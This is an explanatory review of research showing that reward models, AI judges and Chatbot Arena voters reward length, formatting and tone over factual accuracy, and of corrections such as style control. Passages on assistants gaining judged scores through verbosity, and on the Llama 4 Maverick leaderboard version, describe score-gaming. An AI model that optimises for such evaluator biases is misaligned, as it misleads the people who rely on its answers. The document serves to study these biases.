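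Expressed confidence also affects how reward models score answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers and scored them with five reward models, including the leader on a major benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The InstructGPT researchers had suspected that their reward model favored hedging, which suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the training data.

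### Can reward models recognize false claims?

A model that prefers a certain style can still notice errors. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* on 475 factual items. Each has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random choice scores 25%. Some errors arose naturally when models answered real users' questions, and others came from models instructed to insert subtle mistakes. In one item, a fluent explanation of cricket includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches. Two AI judges had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, so an answer with an error that both missed would count as accurate.

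The best reward model picked the accurate answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. Reward models can therefore detect many factual errors, including some that are hard to notice in polished answers.

How well a reward model recognizes factually correct answers depends on its training pairs, and a dataset that is better for teaching another skill can be worse for this one. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base or assistant models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The reward models scored 69% to 75% on factuality when trained on the Tülu 3 preference data, and 60% to 63% when trained on the Skywork data. But the Skywork-trained models were much better at recognizing on-topic answers, scoring 83% to 94%, compared with 71% to 76% for those trained on the Tülu 3 data.

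A reward model that is better at recognizing good answers may not train a better assistant. When the researchers used 17 reward models for PPO, all those with overall scores between 49.8% and 68.5% produced similarly good assistants, as long as the reward model and the assistant had the same origins and training prompts. Ivison and colleagues had found much the same when they switched to a larger reward model.

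### Preference training inside the model

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for the influence of style in a model's internal features. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes the model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as dashes in text or legal terminology.

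The researchers froze the weights of two assistants, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and trained only a small adapter, which strengthens or weakens features at one layer as the model processes each token. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token and doesn't require a copy of the starting model. Everything the adapter learned was therefore a change to features with readable labels.

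An AI classifier sorted the features, with "style" covering punctuation, lists and formatting, and "alignment" covering concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty. In the 2B model, the adapter raised the proportion of active features that were stylistic by 155% and lowered the proportion related to alignment by 44%. In the 9B model, the stylistic proportion rose by 256% and the alignment proportion fell by 54%.

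To test how much the alignment and style features mattered, not just how often they were used, the researchers removed the trained adapter's changes to each group and measured the preference loss, which is lower when the model better separates preferred from rejected answers. In the 2B model, removing the changes to alignment features raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.63, while removing the changes to style features raised it to 5.12. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and less than 6 times as much in the 9B model.

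They then trained new adapters that could not use the style features at all. In the table, TruthfulQA is the multiple-choice form.

| Version | Preference loss | TruthfulQA | School mathematics | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.99 | 55.8 | 53.5 | 8.5 |
| with adapter | 2.58 | 56.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| with adapter, no style features | 3.90 | 60.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.09 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 34.7 |
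| with adapter | 2.46 | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| with adapter, no style features | 2.62 | 62.8 | 18.6 | 5.6 |

Without style features, the 2B adapter fitted the preferences much less well but gained four points on TruthfulQA. The 9B adapter fitted them almost as well as before and gained less than a point. The larger model could evidently fit the raters' preferences using features other than style.

The experiment differs from ordinary training. The adapter severely reduced both models' mathematics scores and left them writing incoherent answers, whereas the 9B model kept its mathematics score when SimPO's creators trained all of its weights. The classifier agreed only moderately with human labels, and its "alignment" group mixes honesty with safety and ethics. The clearest evidence that style crowds out truthfulness comes from a 2-billion-parameter model changed at a single layer, and the weaker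 results at 9 billion give little reason to expect the same effect in far larger systems.

### When style carries information

A preference for certain styles can be reasonable. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer may contain more true claims. If detailed answers in a dataset are usually the better ones, a reward model that can't check the facts will predict raters' choices more accurately by giving some weight to detail. RM-Bench deliberately removes this correlation, so a low Hard score shows that a reward model relies on style cues, but not how often this causes errors in ordinary use.

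Some attempts to remove stylistic preferences have gone too far. Fein and colleagues compared concise versions of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, about 170 words long, with wordy versions of about 480 words. An older reward model favoured the wordy versions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, penalized the wordy versions and more often chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

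Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more of an unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, with drops of 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. On lists, where the models had already been close to human preferences, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

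### How well the 2026 corrections work

Wang and colleagues reweighted the existing training pairs instead of adding new ones. They estimated how giving each pair more weight would affect the reward model's losses on parts of RM-Bench, chose weights to improve performance on the Hard level at the expense of the Easy level, and trained the model again. In one version they set targets for the three difficulty levels, and in another they set separate targets for each level in five subject areas. They averaged the results over five runs.

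| Training of the Gemma 2 9B reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the score rose 14.2 points on Hard but fell 14.0 on Easy. The Normal score, where style neither helps nor hurts, hardly changed. The reward model relied less on style but became no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The weights were also chosen using RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check, and both versions scored lower on it.

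BiasReducer edits the last layer of a trained reward model, the layer that turns the model's internal state into a score, without changing the training data. Liu and colleagues first learned which internal directions vary with attributes such as length and confidence. For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most influence the scores and reduces the last layer's dependence on them. Average accuracy over five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench Hard. On a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons chosen because style conflicted with the preferred answer, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still no better than chance.

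The edit also affected assistants trained with the reward model. Reinforcement learning with the original reward model lengthened Qwen3 4B's answers from 274 to 331 words on average. With the edited reward model, the answers averaged 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher (4.5 out of 10, against 4.3). For a small Llama model, the ratings were practically equal with either reward model. Liu and colleagues did not report whether the answers became more accurate.

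Fein and colleagues did measure correctness. They averaged a reward model's internal states for wordy answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $\mathbf{p}$, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the internal state $\mathbf{h}$ of every new answer before scoring it:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The same approach reduced the penalty for hedging, but it could not stop reward models from favouring agreement with a user's wrong suggestion without causing other problems. It almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward, whose average strength fell from 0.076 to 0.007 when the five reward models each chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. The share of chosen solutions that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

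## SOS-Bench: what AI judges reward

Reward models score answers during training. To compare finished assistants, developers often use AI judges, which are usually general-purpose models prompted with what to look for. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether models that score well with these judges also know more, follow instructions better and behave more safely. For eight of the 19 published training methods and datasets they reviewed, the main text of the paper reported only results from AI judges.

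MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto are two of the best-known benchmarks scored by AI judges. MT-Bench, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, has 80 two-turn conversations, and the judge usually grades each answer from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard-Auto compares answers in pairs. Feuer and colleagues used it for all their experiments on judges.

### How Arena-Hard-Auto produces a score

1. The model answers 500 prompts.
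2. The judge, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, writes its own answer to each prompt.
3. The judge reads the model's answer beside one from a baseline, an earlier version of GPT-4. Its instructions are to correct any mistakes and to consider helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity and missing information.
4. The judge explains its reasoning and picks one of five verdicts: either answer is significantly better, either is slightly better, or they tie.
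5. The judge compares each pair again in the opposite order, in case it favours an answer for its position. This makes 1,000 verdicts per model.
6. The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, turns the verdicts into an estimated win rate against the baseline. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the verdicts gives a margin of error.

Feuer and colleagues varied these steps one at a time. Changing the baseline or the judge's instructions had the largest effect, while leaving out the judge's own answer or the second ordering had very little. Replacing the prompts with questions from Reddit forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the ranking of models. They concluded that the scores depend little on subject matter, although a model that is better at one subject is often better at others too.

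### Five grades and a verdict

In the first experiment, the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions so that it graded each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. They also instructed it not to favour longer answers or let one criterion affect another. The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges.

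The middle column of the table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over the four judges. The last column comes from a separate analysis of GPT-4o's grades for individual answers. It shows how strongly each grade followed a factor that several grades shared, with values near 1 meaning very strongly.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score | Link to the common factor |
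|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.84 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.81 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.10 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | −0.10 |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges give style far more weight than the instructions imply. The figures for conciseness and safety suggest these criteria counted for less. But correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score, so the experiment doesn't show that judges ignored it.

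The grading procedure may also explain the near-perfect correlation for style. The judge gave all its grades in one reply, so a good general impression could have raised several at once. The full set of factors implies a correlation of about 0.81 between GPT-4o's grades for correctness and style, which is very high for qualities the judge was supposed to assess separately. Style also came last in the list of criteria, just before the verdict, and the researchers didn't try other orders.

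The judge also apparently did not apply the definition of style in its instructions, which asked for varied, creative writing without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a synthetic dataset called Magpie and then with DPO received one of the highest scores, above a version of GPT-4. The researchers describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite. One of them opens with "What a fantastic idea!" and consists mostly of lists. Since style scores tracked overall scores almost perfectly, the judge must have graded this model's style highly too. Its style grade may have been little more than a second overall score.

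### What a false statement costs

The second experiment avoids this problem because it changes the answers instead of asking the judge for separate grades. The researchers took answers from the Magpie model trained with DPO, changed all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge the altered versions.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score | A score of 50 would become |
|---|---|---|
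| Repetitive wording | 8% | 46 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5 |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% | 2 |

The judge scored a rude but mostly accurate answer much lower than a polite one with an important error. However, the changes differ greatly in size. In a published example, a user asks for help building a chatbot that answers questions from files. The false version reverses one piece of advice, recommending inconsistent data formatting, and leaves dozens of other lines intact. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout, because the rewriting prompt included the instruction to try to annoy the reader.

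Shortening also removed content. In the example, the original answer explains what two of the suggested PDF-reading tools are for, while the short one only names them. Part of the 63% loss may therefore be a fair penalty for a less useful answer. A fairer comparison would have included answers with several false statements, or with only one sarcastic sentence.

Even so, a 13% loss is small when every answer contains a serious error. The judge did not reward every superficial sign of quality. When the researchers added genuine but unneeded references to another model's answers, that model's score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary.

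Human raters can be just as forgiving of factual errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Wu and Aji then had raters judge each aspect of the answers separately and calculated a ranking for each. This greatly improved the AI judges' evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations.

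### SOS-Bench and the effect of DPO

SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks into a set of 152,380 items, all with fixed answers. It reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. About 85% of the items concern safety, and more than a third of all items come from one test of social bias. Instruction following has only 740 items, so its scores have wide margins of error.

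SOS-Bench's "world knowledge" score covers coding, mathematics, logic puzzles and a harder version of the MMLU exam, but includes no test of simple factual recall. A fall in this score could therefore mean worse reasoning rather than lost facts.

In the third experiment, the researchers applied DPO with UltraFeedback to three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

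| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

World knowledge fell by between 1.0 and 1.8 points, while the judged score rose by between 4.6 and 22.8 points. The losses in knowledge are small but exceed the margins of error, while the changes in instruction following do not. The Magpie model's judged score more than doubled even though its world knowledge fell.

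The experiment covers only models with 8 billion parameters and one preference dataset. Ivison and colleagues found no such loss on MMLU after DPO with the same dataset. SOS-Bench's heavier emphasis on reasoning and the fine-tuning before DPO may each account for some of the difference.

The choice of training method also matters. Feuer and colleagues tried four other preference methods with the UltraChat data. The changes in world knowledge ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.4. The gain came from ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference training in one stage, but it lowered the safety score by almost five points. All four methods raised the judged score. (The size of the rise is uncertain, because the paper gives two different starting scores for the UltraChat model, 9.2 and 4.4.)

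### More data in supervised fine-tuning

The researchers also compared models fine-tuned on datasets of different sizes. World knowledge, instruction following and safety scores tended to rise with the number of examples, and instruction following rose the most. Dataset size and variety predicted these scores better than how the examples were selected, which contradicts LIMA's case for a small, carefully chosen set. The Arena-Hard-Auto score did not follow the same upward trend. Repeating the experiment with Mistral 7B produced the same trends, but weaker.

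The comparison uses existing datasets that differ in much more than size, so it can't prove that adding examples caused the improvement. More varied datasets didn't always score higher, either. Fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of 400,000 mathematics examples, gave a mathematics score of 3.3%, compared with 10.7% for Bagel, a general collection of 4 million examples. But Numina-CoT, another specialized set, reached 13.0%, close to the best score of 13.8%.

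Formatting can also distort scores on tests with fixed answers. Each assistant is designed for a particular conversation layout, with markers that show who is speaking. Using the wrong layout cut one Mistral model's average on LiveBench, a regularly updated test of this kind, from 14.1 to 3.8, even though the model's knowledge was the same.

### Judged scores and fixed-answer tests

Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on two benchmarks that rely on judges or votes and on two collections of fixed-answer tests, LiveBench and Stanford's HELM.

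| Benchmarks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

The paper's abstract goes too far in claiming that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. All eight models were also strong, which tends to make correlations lower than they would be across a wider range of ability.

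The second row of the table favours the judges. Developers built Arena-Hard-Auto to predict which models people will prefer on Chatbot Arena, and it does this fairly well, though it is not a perfect substitute. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, objected when critics used results from Arena-Hard, which contains no human votes, as evidence about its leaderboard. Treating a prediction of people's preferences as a measurement of accuracy is a larger mistake. Arena has since begun to correct its human votes for length, layout and false claims, as the next section describes.

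SOS-Bench's measure of honesty is useful but misnamed. Feuer and colleagues define one model as more honest than another if it scores significantly better on world knowledge, arguing that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. But a model with little knowledge can honestly admit that it doesn't know, and a model with a lot of knowledge can still tell users what they want to hear.

### Judges that favour their own answers

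Arena-Hard-Auto's standard judge and baseline are both versions of GPT-4, so if judges favour their own writing, that could affect its scores. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* showed that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent tell their own text from other writing. Fine-tuned models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

In September, Arena (2026) reported that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. At that rate, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model itself would choose it in 68%. In November, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) described a test in which eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own answer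 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

Simpler comparisons can be misleading, because a model may give its own answers high scores when they are in fact good. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore compare a judge's scores with trusted judgments of the answers' quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports scores from ten recent judges. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 points above other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

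A judge's own factual errors can also be mistaken for self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge tends to make mistakes on questions it answered wrongly itself, so it may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They estimate that allowing for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%. For example, a judge that wrongly learned in training that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 is likely to accept that date from any model, even if the models' names are hidden.

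### Are newer judges less swayed by style?

Judges released since the SOS-Bench study still respond to presentation, though not all in the same way. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All were biased by style, mostly in favour of Markdown over plain prose, and this bias was far larger than the bias from answer order. Three of the judges preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred concise ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The best combination of model and correction method agreed with the reference judgments 71% of the time.

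Length can still sway GPT-4o in other tests. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reported on research from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which changes in length reversed the model's choice 36.6% of the time, and rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed it 39.4% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a judge's average agreement with people can hide such biases.

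*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciStyleBench, which separates style from content more carefully than the SOS-Bench experiments do. It takes 600 research ideas from conference papers and presents each in 15 versions. Some versions change only the presentation, for example by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others remove the substance, add a logical flaw or add useful detail. Human annotators found that about 93% of the style-only rewrites they checked preserved the scientific content.

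The benchmark's style bias index compares the scores of a restyled version, $p$, and a simple paraphrase. The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but those terms cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{SBI}(p)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|J(p)-J(\text{paraphrase})\big|$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score, and the average covers all ideas and five aspects such as novelty and clarity. A lower index is better, but a judge that gave every idea the same score would have a perfect index of zero. Ji and colleagues therefore also measure how often a judge scores a sound idea in plain language above a weak one in impressive language, counting ties as failures.

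| Judge | Style bias index | Sound idea wins | Sound idea wins, with retrieved papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.78 | 94% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 75% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.31 | 63% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 | 1% | 25% |

The smallest model chose the sound idea most often, even though style changed its scores more than those of DeepSeek-V3.2 or the larger Qwen model. Sensitivity to style is evidently separate from the ability to recognize substance. Giving the judges abstracts of up to 50 related papers helped only Llama. DeepSeek's scores varied less with style when it had the abstracts, so it may have given more ties.

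Telling judges to consider the influence of style before scoring made little difference on average. Adding a small model trained to identify each idea's style and warn the judge about it worked much better. With it, the four judges chose the sound idea in 88% to 99% of cases without any retrieved papers. These tests cover the quality of research ideas, not the truth of statements, and they don't include the strongest commercial models of 2026.

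More recent models can also fail as judges when the task is unfamiliar. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash judge social conversations among several people. The models' agreement with human judgments was close to random, and they preferred remarks that sounded like an AI assistant.

On questions with definite answers, a judge's strictness depends more on the model than on the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or not. Prompt design rarely changed how often the judges were right, but detailed prompts lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Two studies could therefore report quite different error rates for the same assistant. None of this work repeats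 the altered-fact experiment with a current judge, so it is unclear whether the 13% penalty would be much larger today.

### Giving the judge something to check against

Giving judges the source text seems to help them find factual errors more than using a better model as the judge does. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judges either an answer alone or the answer with its source text. In one example, an assistant told a user that its documents didn't contain the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the documents, it pointed out that one of them included a price range.

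In a larger test, the researchers scored judges by averaging the share of bad claims they caught and the share of good claims they accepted, so guessing would score 50%. Three judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but the most expensive one couldn't make up for the missing source.

A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer but hurt when many answers were acceptable. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision the article had provided, apparently because good summaries can differ widely.

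Even on short questions, a reference answer isn't always enough. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges using reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list of accepted answers was incomplete. Retrieving relevant facts helped in such cases. Judges also don't always follow the reference. When *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with conflicting ones, even strong judges often relied on their stored knowledge instead. This makes them unreliable at applying references, but it could occasionally protect against a mistaken one.

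Arena-Hard-Auto has the judge write its own reference answer, which is a weaker safeguard. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a judge's own answer improved its verdicts when the answer was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

Poor judgments do more damage when a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they instead told the models to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%.

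## Chatbot Arena: correcting human votes for style and for false claims

The human votes on Chatbot Arena have weaknesses of their own, and benchmarks that predict those votes, such as Arena-Hard-Auto, can share them. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in 2023, and the company Arena (formerly LMArena) now runs it. The site's operators have made two large corrections to the ranking, adjusting the votes for length and layout since 2024 and checking the claims in the answers since 2026.

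### How blind votes become a ranking

In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and only then does the site reveal the models' names. The site does not show voters whether either answer is true.

Arena calls each comparison a battle. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the battles at once, so that beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. It then converts the results to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where model A's expected share of wins against model B depends on the difference between their ratings $R$:

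$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of battles, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. Many leading models are less than 10 points apart, so Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow.

Arena also filters the votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that removing repeated prompts cut about 10% of votes in July 2025, and that less than 4% of votes came from conversations in which users tried to find out which model they were talking to. Arena later excluded voters with statistically unusual patterns. None of these filters removes sincere votes for answers that are well written but false.

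### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The first correction for style was for AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares models with a baseline on 805 prompts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that they could shift a model's score just by changing how much detail they asked for. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible, though its stored knowledge was the same each time.

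They asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. To estimate this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $b$ is the baseline, and the $\theta$ terms stand for their general quality. The middle term depends on the difference in length, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so extra words count for less once an answer is much longer. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

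GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledged that Arena's voters may themselves focus on surface features instead of factuality.

The correction also left some room for manipulation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reported that changing only the requested length moved a Llama 3 8B model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

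### The 2024 style control

In August 2024, LMSYS applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens with two puzzles that users had raised: why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude ranked so low. Its method adds four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature $f$, the regression uses the difference between the answers relative to their total:

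$$z=\text{normalize}\Big(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\Big),\qquad P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Dividing by the total makes a given difference count for more when the answers are short. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this measure, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. The outer "normalize" step rescales the features so that their coefficients $\gamma$ are comparable. The $\beta$ terms are the models' strengths after removing the measured effects of style.

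Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B and always writes the longer, more heavily formatted answer. The coefficients below are invented, and the example leaves out the final rescaling.

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Relative difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 600 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Lists | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
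| Headers | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bold passages | 7 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | | | 0.50 |

A win rate of 60% corresponds to a value of 0.41 inside $\sigma$. Style accounts for 0.50, which leaves −0.09 for the difference in strength. If the answers had the same length and formatting, A would win about 48% of battles. Correcting for style therefore turns A's 70-point lead on Arena's scale into a 16-point deficit.

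Battles between A and B alone could not produce these coefficients, because A's answers are always longer, so the effect of their length cannot be separated from the effect of their quality. The regression has to estimate the effect of length from battles in which the difference in length varies, including those between other models. It assumes that this effect is the same in every battle.

In the real data, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a model with a one-unit advantage in length would get about 56% of the votes against an equally strong model, and one with the same advantage in lists would get less than 51%.

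Length had the largest effect partly because formatted answers also tend to be long. When LMSYS controlled only for layout, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high as with length included. When it controlled only for length, the coefficient for length was 0.267, almost the same as with layout included. Much of voters' apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers.

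The table shows how the correction changed the overall ranking. Models can share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Layout only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
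| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o mini fell five, while Claude 3 Opus rose six. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to joint first. Length had the largest coefficient, but for some models, controlling for layout alone changed the rank more than controlling for length alone. This is possible because a coefficient describes the average battle, and a model with unusual formatting can gain or lose more than average.

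### What the style correction can remove by mistake

LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that longer answers may also be better. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would then count some of that improvement as an effect of length and subtract it from the model's score. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

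Some evidence suggests that voters reward content. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) found that in about 7,000 battles between models with search tools, votes tended to go to answers containing more of the key facts. Longer answers can include more of these facts, so a penalty for length could also penalize useful information. Arena noticed that style affected votes differently for search answers, and in August 2025 it returned its search ranking to the plain Bradley-Terry formula.

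Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a rival leaderboard, asks people to compare answers during their ordinary conversations. An answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, possibly because they associated the wait with careful thought. Controlling for loading time moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. But thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts, so this control probably removed some credit for better answers.

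Style control can also correct too little, because it adjusts only for features that someone chose to measure. The original four do not include flattery, a confident tone, or whether an answer is true.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high Arena ranking, but the ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released one. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control (1307 points). The released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

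Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than usual, and often contained emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it would tighten its policies. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that Meta had trained on test sets and blamed early reports of uneven quality on unfinished implementations.

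Style control lowered the experimental version's rank by three places, while replacing it with the released version lowered the rank by thirty. Ranks exaggerate the difference, because many models had nearly the same score. Even so, length and layout seem to explain only part of the experimental version's appeal. The rest may have come from its tone, which style control did not adjust for, or from better answers. Neither ranking shows whether its answers were more accurate.

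### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

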